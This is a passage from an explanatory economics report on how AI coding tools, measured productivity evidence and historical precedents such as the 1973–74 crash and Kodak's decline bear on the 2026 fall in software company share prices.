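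Exposures of this kind may not follow what AI can technically do. Borri and colleagues converted firms' exposure to growth in AI use into an exposure for each occupation. Existing measures of how far AI can perform an occupation's tasks explained less than 2% of the differences in exposure between occupations. Occupations with more non-routine analytical work, which seem to include programming, tended to have lower exposures. This could mean that investors care more about who profits from AI than about whose work it can do, or that the exposures are mostly noise.

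The meaning of "productivity" also matters. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found that AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Investors who foresaw both would base their valuations mainly on the increase in releases, since customers pay for finished software.

### Whether AI risk raises required returns

The discount-rate explanation would be more convincing if investors were known to demand extra return for bearing AI risk. Yanhui Shen tested this with news reports in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026). Out of 387,051 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025, Shen selected 7,787 that mentioned both AI and some kind of risk. Their share of all articles rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025.

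A statistical model sorted the articles into recurring topics, which Shen matched to the categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public catalogue of AI risks. Four categories appeared often enough to use: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and socioeconomic and environmental harm. For each, Shen built a daily index of news coverage and measured how strongly each share moved when coverage was unexpectedly high. If investors care about a risk, shares with high exposure to it should have different average returns from those with low exposure.

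Misinformation was the only one of the four categories to show a reliable effect. Shares with high exposure to it earned between 0.49% and 0.57% more a month than shares with low exposure, after adjustment for other known influences on returns. The effect was positive and statistically significant in all 30 versions of a further test, which varied the control variables and the period used to measure exposure.

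The label is misleading, however. Shen found that the news on the days when the misinformation index peaked was mainly about AI policy, such as the passage of the EU AI Act and American executive orders. Shen interprets this coverage as a sign that policy is becoming clearer. On this reading, highly exposed shares do well when policy becomes clearer and badly when it becomes less clear, so investors want a higher return for holding them. This is plausible, but Shen arrived at it after seeing the results. Shen had originally expected misinformation to matter partly because it could damage trust and the information that investors rely on.

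The premium, 6–7% a year between the high and low groups, is large enough to affect share prices. If the example firm's exposure rose by a third of the gap between the two groups, its discount rate would rise by about two percentage points, which would account for nearly all of the 25% fall.

But the study gives little support to the idea that this happened to software companies in 2026. Its data end in December 2025, before the fall. Socioeconomic harm, which includes job losses, was the category closest to investors' fears, and it earned no reliable premium. That category also covers energy use and environmental damage, so opposite effects on different firms may have cancelled out. None of the four categories measures the risk that customers will replace a company's product.

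AI might lower the return that investors require from some companies. Kris Shen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty*, argues that new opportunities from AI make firms more like growth companies, which have lower expected returns, while uncertainty about regulation raises expected returns. An analyst who assumes that AI news always raises the discount rate could therefore be wrong about the direction of the change.

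### Did investors contradict themselves?

In early 2026 some investors were selling software shares because AI might replace the software, while others were selling shares in the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres, because their AI spending might never pay off. Vivek Arya of Bank of America called this a paradox. *The SaaSpocalypse Paradox* presents the argument that AI tools cannot be replacing business software on a large scale if they earn a poor return, and that if they are replacing it, the hyperscalers must be earning extraordinary returns.

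A technology can be very useful to customers but unprofitable for its suppliers, so the second half of this argument does not follow. Suppose companies spend $100 billion a year on software, and AI agents can replace $40 billion of it. AI suppliers have spent $200 billion on data centres, and running the agents costs them $8 billion a year. The table compares, in billions of dollars a year, a market where suppliers can charge high prices with one where several similar models compete. The example ignores the cost of replacing worn-out equipment.

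| | High AI prices | Strong competition |
|---|---|---|
| Sales lost by software vendors | 40 | 40 |
| Customers' payments for AI | 30 | 12 |
| AI suppliers' profit after running costs | 22 | 4 |
| Return on $200 billion of data centres | 11% | 2% |
| Customers' saving | 10 | 28 |

If competition is strong, software vendors lose $40 billion of sales, the data centres are a terrible investment, and customers receive nearly all the benefit. An investor who expected this would be right to sell both kinds of share. Cheap AI would probably hurt the vendors more than shown in the table, because switching would be worthwhile for more customers.

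Timing can also reconcile the two fears. Microsoft spent a record $37.5 billion on capital investment in one quarter, about two-thirds of it on short-lived chips. If those chips last five years, they must earn back their cost by the early 2030s. AI could improve too slowly to pay for today's chips but still replace enough software after ten years to justify a large fall in software shares now.

The spending may also pay off only if AI succeeds more than software investors feared. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) applies reverse valuation to spending instead of share prices. The five largest American technology firms invested $380 billion in 2025, and forecasters expected them to invest about twice as much in 2026. In the paper's model, the increase makes sense if a boom would raise AI-sector productivity to about 2.7 times its earlier level.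 A smaller boom could bring these firms disappointing returns while still giving customers agents good enough to replace simple programs.

Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* points out that the figure of 2.7 depends on the firms having accurate expectations. Companies that fear losing a winner-takes-all race may build too much, which would make the implied productivity gain too high. Their spending also reflects managers' beliefs, so it is not contradictory for shareholders to sell because they think the managers are wrong. Economists disagree about the effects of AI at least as widely. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) cite some who think it could greatly accelerate economic growth and others who think wide adoption could slow it.

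The share prices of a hyperscaler and a software company can both fall even if nobody holds both fears at once. Suppose there are three possible futures, in which the shares have the following values.

| Future | Hyperscaler | Software company | Old probability | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI disappoints | 50 | 100 | 20% | 35% |
| AI helps existing software firms | 110 | 110 | 60% | 30% |
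| AI replaces much software | 120 | 40 | 20% | 35% |

At the old probabilities, the hyperscaler is worth 100 and the software company 94. At the new ones, they are worth 92.5 and 82. Both share prices fall only because investors now think the comfortable middle future is less likely, even though no single future is bad for both companies. News that AI is more powerful but also more expensive than people thought could have this effect.

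It is also unclear whether investors as a whole doubted the AI boom for most of 2026. Jose reported that by 6 October the Philadelphia semiconductor index had gained 87.5% for the year, compared with 5% for the software index. Chip makers' gains show that investors expected spending on data centres to continue, but not necessarily that they expected it to pay off, because hyperscalers pay chip makers whether or not the data centres turn out to be profitable.

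Many finance scholars were unsure how even a successful AI boom would affect share prices. The Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* reports a survey asking whether an AI-driven productivity boom in services over the next five years would substantially reduce the valuations of firms with many white-collar employees. Weighted by confidence, the answers were 61% "uncertain", 29% "disagree" and 10% "agree". The survey followed a widely read post by Citrini Research, which described a scenario in which AI ruined many established businesses while the owners of computing power grew rich. Anil Kashyap, one of the experts, objected that the scenario required large organisations to change far faster than they plausibly could.

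Arya's charge does apply to anyone who believes both that AI spending will fail because the tools hardly work and that companies will soon replace their main software with those tools. These outcomes exclude each other, so their probabilities cannot add up to more than 100%, and an investor who gave each a 70% chance would be making a mistake. But competition, timing or greater uncertainty could also have caused both groups of shares to fall, so the fall does not show that many investors made this mistake.

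## What AI coding tools have delivered so far, set against prices

An AI coding tool changes a software company's profits only if someone reviews and releases the code it writes, and customers use the product and pay for it. By late 2026 researchers had measured AI's effects at most of these stages. They found enormous increases in the amount of code, modest increases in finished software, and only scattered changes in what people use and buy.

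### Do programmers work faster?

The best-known early experiment found that AI slowed programmers down. In 2025 METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, had 16 experienced developers complete 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. The abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reports that the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI. The gap between their estimates and the measured times is a good reason to distrust programmers' own estimates, but the slowdown itself is out of date, because most of the developers were using older models, Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

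METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task times by 18% for the ten developers who had also been in the first trial and by 4% for the 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals included zero, running from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase for the returning developers and from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase for the new ones.

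These estimates are probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of developers told METR that they had kept some tasks out of the trial to avoid doing them without AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI, and AI saves 10% of the time on eight of them and 90% on the other two. The true saving is 26%, but if the developer leaves out the two tasks on which AI helps most, the trial will measure only 10%. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much.

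METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median answers were that AI made them three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question about value was worded. One reason for the difference is that people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped, such as building a dashboard their project hardly needs. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the questions about value. METR could see the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

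### From lines of code to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub before and after they adopted AI tools. They matched each one with a developer who had been similarly active exactly a year earlier, because many developers from the same year may have been using AI privately.

The table shows how much more the adopters produced 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of related changes, a pull request is a request for colleagues to add changes to the main version of a project, and a release is a version published for users.

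| Output | Autocomplete | Agents supervised in real time | Agents working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured |

The paper's headline figures, 180% more commits but only 30% more releases, come from adding up the rows. The researchers did not observe any one group of developers making the whole gain, since the autocomplete users adopted their tool in 2022 and the others in 2025. The 30% also excludes agents working alone, because the researchers could not isolate their contribution to releases. Without those agents, commits rose by about 145%, still far more than the 30% rise in releases.

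The averages give a hobbyist who goes from one commit a week to two the same weight as a professional who goes from 20 to 40. With supervised agents, commits rose by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active quarter. When each group is weighted by its earlier output, total commits rose by roughly 70%, well below the 109% in the table.

People may also adopt a tool just as they start a busy period, which would make the tool look more effective than it is. To test for this, the researchers repeated the analysis for Docker, a programming tool without AI, and found a lasting 23% increase in commits. Busy periods therefore cannot explain most of the increase in commits among users of AI tools. The evidence on releases is weaker. Releases rose 29% among users of Claude Code, but the estimates for GitHub's supervised agent and OpenAI's Codex were close to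 zero.

### Why so much code leads to so few releases

The researchers' explanation is that each stage needs human work as well as the output of the stage before. If AI multiplies the code but the reviewers have no more time, much of the code has to wait. Their model describes how a gain passes from one stage to the next:

$$G_s=\left[\theta\,G_{s-1}^{\rho}+(1-\theta)\right]^{1/\rho},\qquad \rho=\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

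*G*ₛ is the factor by which output grows at stage *s*, and *θ* is how much that stage depends on the output of the previous one. *σ* is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more output from the previous stage can make up for a shortage of human work. When *σ* is 0, it cannot, just as extra buses are useless without drivers. When *σ* is above 1, much more code could largely make up for a shortage of reviewers.

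The model fits the autocomplete results best with *θ* = 0.75 and *σ* = 0.25, which makes *ρ* equal to −3. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28, which in the model increases files by 54%, commits by 30% and, after three more stages, releases by 9.1%. If autocomplete had produced an unlimited amount of code, releases would have risen by about 9.5%. The model therefore implies that the tools of 2022 had already delivered almost all the benefit of writing code faster, and that any large further gain has to come from AI doing the later work.

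Agents seem to be doing some of it. Supervised agents raised files, commits and pull requests by more than the model predicts from the extra code alone. Agents working alone clearly beat the prediction only for pull requests, which they can create themselves. The 30% is therefore not a ceiling, and an agent that could test, review and release software reliably might raise releases much more. The model is very simple, with the same two parameters at every stage, so its exact predictions deserve little trust. In an article by MIT Sloan, Demirer suggested that companies could also ease the bottleneck by making teams smaller and moving people to merging, releasing and maintaining software.

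### More apps, but no more use

The researchers also looked at app stores. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before agents became common to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome browser extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026, and new apps on Google's Play Store recovered modestly from a long decline.

Yet the total number of ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months did not rise in any of these stores. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from about 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be worse, or people may not have time to discover them, and the data do not show which.

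This is mildly good news for software vendors, because a new rival that nobody uses does them little harm. But the data do not include business software or tools that companies build for themselves, which never appear in an app store, so the study cannot test one of investors' main fears, that customers will build software instead of renting it.

### Inside one software company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a medium-sized SaaS company, the kind of firm whose shares fell. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

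AI probably caused only part of that increase. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Two other methods gave estimates of 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero, though both may understate a benefit that grows with use. The typical pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Features and bug fixes also made up more of the total. Still, the researchers had no measure of what the extra code was worth to customers.

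Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller figure could be due to chance. If this holds elsewhere, it puts incumbents at a disadvantage, because their main products often rely on old code, while a newcomer can start with a clean design that AI handles well. The researchers could not tell, however, whether the difference came from the age of the code or from the more modern technology in the newer projects.

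Monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856, or roughly $19 per pull request, at the end of the study in April 2026. At that rate, the tool costs about $10,000 per developer a year, so it pays for itself if it makes an engineer who costs $200,000 a year about 5% more productive.

Reviewers also had more to do. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers approved many more changes without comment, and the share of pull requests with a human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The company did not have to reverse more changes than before, though hurried reviewers may miss problems that surface later. In the developer survey for *Who Pays the Review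 Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 respondents said they had more pull requests to review after AI-written ones became common.

Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton found a similar bottleneck in data on 100,000 engineers at 500 companies. According to Jellyfish, which supplied the data, AI made coding faster without an apparent loss of quality, but engineers did not ship significantly more features. In *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?*, Chen and Stratton also classified about 17 million work items by type. The share of tasks that rely on coding and need little knowledge of the company rose by one percentage point from 54%. Engineers seem to have spent the time they saved on slightly more coding, not on planning or design. These results concern interactive tools such as Copilot and Cursor, and agents may have quite different effects.

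Anthropic, an AI developer, reported the largest gains, saying its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that coding agents must have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, assuming that each line was as useful and concise as before. Others at METR disagree. The assumption looks generous because lines of code grew far more than any other measure in the GitHub results.

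### What executives report

The effects on company finances have been much smaller. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 financial executives between November 2025 and January 2026. On average, the executives said AI of all kinds had raised labour productivity by 1.8% in 2025 and expected a gain of 3.0% in 2026.

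The researchers also asked executives how AI had changed revenue and employment, and calculated productivity gains from the answers. The gains were about 0.8% in finance and other high-skill services and about 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services. Baslandze and colleagues think the extra revenue is probably still to come. The executives may also be too optimistic about their own firms, as the programmers in METR's first trial were about their own work.

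Executives in the survey expected AI to reduce total employment by less than 0.4% in 2026. If seats fell in step with jobs, vendors that charge by the seat would lose little revenue. But large companies expected to cut staff while small ones expected to hire, and executives expected the share of routine clerical jobs to fall by more than two percentage points over three years. Vendors of software for clerical staff at large companies therefore have more reason to worry.

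A later survey by the consultancy McKinsey shows a similar gap between individual productivity gains and company profits. ITPro reported that 80% of respondents said AI had improved their own productivity, but only 37% of organisations said it had added anything to operating profit, about the same share as a year earlier.

### What software buyers have done

In the same McKinsey survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product because it could build what it needed with coding agents. Among technology companies the figure was about four in ten, according to Columbus' *Software isn't dying, it's being repriced* (2026). The survey collected 1,719 responses from 97 countries in May and June 2026, according to Malo and colleagues. In *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) found that only about two in ten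 organisations, and 31% of larger ones, were expanding their use of coding agents beyond trials.

This is the most direct evidence that customers have begun to build instead of buy, but the lost sales could be tiny. Suppose each skipped product would have cost 0.5% of an organisation's yearly software budget. If 32% of similar organisations each skipped one, vendors would lose 0.16% of their sales. Some might never have bought the product, and some may go back to a vendor once they have to maintain what they built.

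US national statistics show no shift towards firms building their own software. Malo and colleagues report that purchased packaged software rose from 46.3% of US software investment in 2022 to 49.6% in 2025, while in-house software fell from 14.0% to 13.3%. The figures end before the events of 2026. They also value in-house software by what firms pay their developers, so they will not change if AI agents let the same developers build twice as much.

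Installation counts are more up to date. Malo and colleagues used data from Homebrew, a program many developers use to install software. Yearly installations of Notion, a commercial note-taking and planning program, rose from 6,140 in 2019 to 60,782 in 2026, and its open-source rival AppFlowy had only 2.4% as many. Installations of Postman, which developers use to test connections between programs, also more than doubled, but those of its free rival Bruno rose from almost none to 75,820, or 54% of Postman's total. Work on Bruno began before ChatGPT came out, so coding agents did not create it, but its growth shows that a free product can quickly win users from an established one.

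Stack Overflow is a more extreme case. Programmers asked 99.1% fewer questions a month there in September 2026 than in 2022. The decline had begun years before ChatGPT. Leaving was also unusually easy, because nobody had to move data, retrain colleagues or cancel a contract. A company replacing its accounting system has to do all three, so we should expect the switch to take much longer, even if the replacement is good.

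### What vendors' results can show

Salesforce shows how far a company's results and its share price can diverge. In late summer 2026 it reported quarterly revenue of $11 billion, and Columbus called the quarter its strongest in four years. Henriques (2026) reported in *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't* that annual recurring revenue from Agentforce, the company's platform for AI agents, had grown from $100 million to $1.5 billion within 18 months of launch. Yet the shares were down about 20% for the year at the time, and more than 30% by late November.

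Henriques thinks investors misjudged Salesforce, because AI agents need the customer records it holds. The growth of Agentforce gives this some support, but $1.5 billion is only about 3% of Salesforce's annual revenue at $11 billion a quarter. Some customers may also have bought Agentforce instead of more Salesforce seats. Total revenue growth is therefore a better test, and it was below 10% a year.

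Even total revenue responds slowly to customers' decisions, because many business customers sign contracts that last several years. Suppose all of a vendor's customers have three-year contracts, a third of which expire each year. If 9% of customers decide to build their own software, only about 3% can leave in the first year. A vendor that would otherwise have grown 10% still grows about 7%, and its managers can plausibly blame a weak economy.

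Renewal figures would show the damage sooner, especially if vendors published them by product and customer size. A useful measure is net revenue retention, the amount last year's customers pay this year as a percentage of what they paid last year. It falls when customers leave, give up seats or negotiate lower prices, and it excludes new customers, whose spending could hide those losses. Profit margins can mislead because a vendor can raise its margin for a few years by laying off engineers, even while its customers are preparing to leave.

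### Comparing the results with the fall in prices

The gains measured so far would help a typical vendor, but a small loss of customers would cancel them. The hypothetical vendor in the earlier example spent $12 million a year on engineering and had $15 million in cash flow. If its engineers could release 30% more software, it could keep releasing at its old rate for about $9.2 million and save $2.8 million, before paying for the AI tools. Losing about 6% of its seats would cost it the same amount. So the vendor's shares could reasonably fall even if everything its managers say about productivity is true.

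The fall in prices also does not require large losses soon. In the earlier example, a subscriber's value fell from $667 to $500 when the yearly chance of leaving rose from 5% to 10%. If the extra risk begins only after five years, the subscriber is worth about $587, or 12% less than the original $667, even though the vendor's revenue is unaffected until then. This is one possible explanation for the recovery in the autumn of 2026. Investors who came to believe that disruption would arrive five years later than they had feared could reasonably reverse about half of the fall.

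If the purchases that companies skipped in 2026 came to 0.16% of sales, they were far smaller than an extra loss of 5% a year, but they would reach 5% in five years if they doubled every year. Nobody knows whether they will double even once, and the 0.16% rests on an invented product price. The example shows only that one early survey is compatible with both a false alarm and serious disruption.

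The comparison with prices also depends on how we measure productivity. If market prices implied a productivity gain of 25%, investors would seem far too cautious judged by commits, about right judged by releases, and too optimistic judged by the use of new apps.

The studies also describe older tools than the ones investors are thinking about. The GitHub data end in March 2026, and He and colleagues' data end in April. Malo and colleagues estimate that the length of software tasks leading agents can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every 129 days since 2023, or grown roughly sevenfold a year. An investor valuing a company in December 2026 has to guess what agents will do in 2030 and beyond, with measurements from a year earlier as a starting point.

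### The productivity J-curve

Economists have another reason to expect weak results at first. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026) explains that a technology with many uses, such as electricity or computers, requires firms to redesign their work, train staff, and develop new software and business models. This takes time and money but produces nothing that the statistics immediately count as output. Measured productivity can therefore dip before it rises, in a J-shaped curve.

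Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each produce $100,000 of output a year. For two years, six of them stop their normal work to reorganise the firm around AI. Output falls from $10 million to $9.4 million, so measured productivity drops by 6%. In the third year everyone returns to normal work and is 12% more productive than before, so output rises to $11.2 million. A researcher who studied the firm in its second year would conclude that AI had made it less productive, while one who compared the second and third years would overstate the 12% gain as 19%.

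Investors who foresaw this would raise the firm's share price at the start. At a discount rate of 10%, the two bad years cost about $1 million in present value, while an extra $1.2 million every year from the third year on is worth about $9.9 million. If the firm can keep the gain, its value rises by almost $9 million when its productivity begins to fall.

The evidence for a J-curve in software is mixed. Output rose as soon as developers adopted AI at the company that He and colleagues studied, and commits on GitHub also jumped at once, with no initial dip in the amount of code. The early burden seems to fall on reviewers and on budgets for AI tools. The executives' reports fit the theory better, since the executives believed AI had already raised their staff's productivity by more than was visible in revenue.

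Believers in a technology can also misuse the J-curve to explain away bad results. Early gains may be small whether a technology will eventually transform the economy or disappoint, so they are poor evidence for either outcome. The theory predicts that firms which adopted AI early and spent heavily on reorganising should pull ahead of the rest within a few years. If they do not, we should stop expecting the delayed gains.

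### Results that would show investors were wrong

Software shares were priced for much more disruption in April 2026 than in October. The table lists results that would suggest investors overestimated that disruption in April or underestimated it in October.

| Evidence | Too much fear in April | Too little fear in October |
|---|---|---|
| Renewals | Existing customers keep paying about as much as before | Net revenue retention falls by several percentage points across many vendors |
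| Homemade software | Companies abandon it and go back to vendors | Companies still use it after two or three years, and replace more products |
| Releases | Stay far behind the growth in code | Start to catch up as AI takes over review and testing |
| New products | Attract few users | Win paying customers from incumbents |
| Vendors' profits | Rise because engineering costs less | Fall as lower prices and model fees outweigh the savings |

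These results would be weak evidence unless several of them agreed, since lower retention could come from a recession, for example, and higher profits from layoffs. Comparing vendors whose products are easy to replace with vendors whose products are not would help, because a recession should hurt both groups, while coding agents should mainly hurt the first.

Makers of simple tools such as PDF editors and screen recorders should therefore provide the earliest test, because customers can replace these products most cheaply and often pay by the month. If these makers keep their customers and prices through 2028, it will be hard to argue that companies are about to replace payroll and accounting systems. If they lose much of their revenue, the danger to other vendors will depend on whether agents have also become good at maintaining complicated software, which so far has been much harder for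 them than writing it.

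## How markets priced earlier technological revolutions

It may take years for software companies' accounts to show whether investors were right to fear AI in early 2026. For earlier technologies, we already know what happened to the incumbents, so we can check whether their share prices fell in advance. Economists disagree. Some think investors in the early 1970s foresaw the computer revolution more than a decade ahead. Others find that investors took little notice of digital photography shortly before it destroyed the market for film.

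### Computers and the crash of 1973–74

In 1973 and 1974 American share prices had their longest and steepest fall since the 1930s. *The Stock Market and the Economy* (1975) put shareholders' losses at $525 billion, or 43%. Adjusted for inflation, the fall was 57%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *New Technology May Cause Stock Volatility* (2012), and prices did not start to rise again until the 1980s.

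Greenwood and Jovanovic (1999), in *The IT Revolution and the Stock Market*, proposed that investors had marked down established companies because information technology (IT) would make their methods obsolete. Hobijn and Jovanovic (2001) developed this idea in *The Information-Technology Revolution and the Stock Market*, arguing that the listed companies of the day were not ready to use IT and that new firms would bring it in only after the mid-1980s. Share prices fell right away, they argued, because investors foresaw this.

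A valuable invention could lower share prices because the firms that would profit from it were not yet listed on the stock market. Suppose all listed firms together pay their shareholders $10 billion a year. At a discount rate of 10% and with no growth, they are worth $100 billion. Investors then learn that after ten years new firms will earn $20 billion a year from an invention, while the old firms' earnings will drop to $2 billion a year. Values in the table are in billions of dollars.

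| | Old firms | New firms | Value of the stock market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the news | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Just after the news | 69 | 77 | 69 |
| Five years later | 50 | 124 | 50 |
| Ten years later, when the new firms list | 20 | 200 | 220 |

The stock market falls by 31% on the news, even though the combined value of all firms, listed and private, rises by 46%. The old firms' earnings stay the same for ten years. When the market later booms, the original shareholders gain only if they have bought into the new firms.

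The American market followed a similar path. *Technology and the Stock Market* (Jovanovic, 2000) reports that the market's total value fell from 113% of GDP in 1968 to 45% in 1974, stayed there for a decade, and reached 132% by 1996. Companies already listed in 1968 accounted for less than a fifth of the rise after 1981. Microsoft did not list until 1986, and according to the St. Louis Fed article, firms take an average of 20 years to go from their main invention to a stock market listing. Anthropic was much quicker, and listed nine months after the worst of the February selling in software.

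*The Information Technology Revolution and the Stock Market* (2000), an earlier version of the paper, sets out the argument's three assumptions: that investors anticipated IT by early 1973, that incumbents resisted it, and that takeovers did not force them to change until the mid-1980s. The argument needs the third because otherwise a better manager could have bought an old firm cheaply and installed computers, and the prospect of such bids would have supported the firm's share price.

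Jovanovic suggests that investors could have foreseen the rise of IT, since Intel had developed its second computer chip by late 1972 and affordable personal computers existed within two years. The best evidence that they did foresee it is that shares in the industries that used IT most fell furthest in 1973–74. Small companies' shares also outperformed those of large ones by a factor of nearly four between 1974 and 1982, which fits the idea that large firms were resisting the new technology. Households did not cut their spending after losing so much wealth, and may have expected higher incomes later, but high inflation could also have persuaded them to spend their money before it lost value.

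### Oil, inflation and slower growth

The oil embargo, which most people would blame for the crash, cannot have started the decline in share prices. Prices peaked on 11 January 1973, and Arab producers did not begin the embargo until October. American Heritage's *Will the current bull market die spectacularly, à la 1929* reports that prices fell 20% between 26 October and 12 December.

Jovanovic rejects the oil explanation because energy was a small part of most companies' costs, and because shares in oil-intensive industries fell no further than others. Alpanda and Peralta-Alva (2004), in *Oil Crisis, Energy-Saving Technological Change and the Stock Market Crash of 1973-74*, confirm that across manufacturing industries the correlation between the fall in market value and energy's share of costs before the crisis was only 0.09. But they think this is the wrong comparison, because expensive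 oil made it worthwhile to replace machines that wasted energy, which made the old machines less valuable. The industries that lost the most value should therefore be those that later saved the most energy, and the correlation between these was 0.41.

To estimate the size of this effect, they built a model of an economy with two kinds of equipment, one more energy-efficient than the other. The efficient kind requires a large initial investment, so firms ignore it until energy prices jump. Firms cannot convert their old machines into new ones, so the old machines lose value. When they used actual energy prices and chose efficiency gains to match the fall in American energy use, the model produced a 25% drop in market value, about half the actual drop.

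Neither theory accounts well for investment. Peralta-Alva calculated that if IT was good enough to explain the crash, it should also have doubled investment, but investment did not double. The oil model predicts much too large a fall in investment.

Slower economic growth could explain the crash even if neither oil nor computers played a part. American productivity growth halved in the mid-1970s. The St. Louis Fed article gives the example of a firm that pays a dividend of $100, which investors expect to grow 3% a year. At an interest rate of 5%, the firm is worth $5,250. If investors instead expect growth of 1.5%, its value drops 43% to $3,000, although its dividend has not fallen.

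The crash is therefore weak evidence that investors foresaw the computer revolution. American Heritage lists inflation, interest rates and the possible impeachment of President Nixon as investors' growing worries in the autumn of 1973. Investors can act on beliefs that no journalist records, and the losses in IT-intensive industries need an explanation. But economists proposed foresight as the explanation in 1999, when everyone knew that IT had succeeded. The theory can also be made to fit different dates, and Greenwood and Jovanovic's version has investors marking shares down in the late 1960s, before Intel's chips existed.

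### What analysts wrote about digital cameras

*Financial market reactions following technological discontinuities* (Benner, 2008) examined what professional analysts wrote when digital technology threatened film photography and when internet telephony threatened ordinary telephone lines. Their reports hardly mentioned either threat. For several years, the new technologies also had little apparent effect on analysts' recommendations or the incumbents' share prices.

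INFORMS's *Securities Analysts' Reports Slow Adoption of New Technology* (2010) describes a companion study in which Benner coded 814 reports on Kodak and Polaroid that five brokers published between 1990 and 2001. From 1990 to 1996, the analysts mentioned Kodak's Advanced Photo System, which combined film with digital features, 144 times. They never mentioned Kodak's new digital camera, the DCS 100, while the press published 493 articles about the company's digital products. When analysts upgraded Kodak's shares, they consistently cited the performance of film. They began to acknowledge how important digital photography had become only in the final year of the period.

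Benner also analyzed 420 analyst reports on four American telephone companies from 2002 to 2005. The reports ignored the companies' internet telephone services but referred nearly 800 times to the companies' applications for permission to offer long-distance calls over the old network.

These studies cover six companies in two industries, and Benner chose technologies that had already proved to be serious threats. Analysts' silence is also imperfect evidence of what investors believed, because an analyst who rates a share for the coming year has little reason to discuss a product that will not matter for ten years.

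The finding about share prices is even harder to interpret, because investors didn't learn on a single day that film was doomed. Suppose they marked Kodak down by 40% over ten years, or about 5% a year. If the share's yearly return has a standard deviation of 30%, its average return over ten years has a standard error of 9.5 percentage points, so a markdown of this size could easily go unnoticed.

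### Kodak's shares and its film business

Kodak's managers saw the danger long before most analysts wrote about it. In 1978, the company forecast that digital technology would replace film in the 2000s, according to *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey towards Strategic Renewal* (Vinokurova and Kapoor, 2022). Kodak invested heavily in digital products, but for years few people wanted them, while film sales kept growing and made large profits. A former executive also says in *The Real Lessons From Kodak's Decline* (MIT Sloan Management Review) that the company's leaders followed the shift closely.

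Kodak's share price reached a record $94.75 in February 1997 but had fallen 37%, to $59.63, by September. The Los Angeles Times' *What Will Develop a Better Kodak* blamed the fall on current problems in the film business. Fuji had cut its prices by 20%, and Kodak's share of the American film market, once as high as 80%, was down to 66%. The article predicted that photography would boom as people in China, India and other large countries bought cameras. Kodak was already selling $1.5 billion of digital products a year, about 9% of its sales, at a loss of more than $100 million.

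How much should the shares have fallen if investors had believed Kodak's own forecast? Suppose cash from film grows 3% a year, investors require a return of 10%, and film will earn nothing after 2005. The fraction of the film business's value that comes from cash after year *N* is

$$\left(\frac{1+g}{1+r}\right)^N=\left(\frac{1.03}{1.10}\right)^N$$

In 1978, with 27 years to go, the end of film would have removed only 17% of that value, but by 1997, with eight years left, it would have removed 59%. Investors who trusted the forecast would therefore have paid less and less for each dollar of film profit during the 1980s and 1990s, even as sales grew.

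Investors could have seen a small chance that film would soon disappear and still paid a record price for Kodak shares in 1997, since a 25% chance would have lowered their value by only 15%. They are unlikely to have paid that much if they were nearly certain of it. They may also have expected Kodak to do well from digital photography, and it did become the leading seller of digital cameras in the mid-2000s. But customers who bought a digital camera no longer had to keep buying film, which had earned Kodak its high profits. An investor could therefore have foreseen the rise of digital cameras, and even Kodak's success in selling them, and still have badly overvalued the shares.

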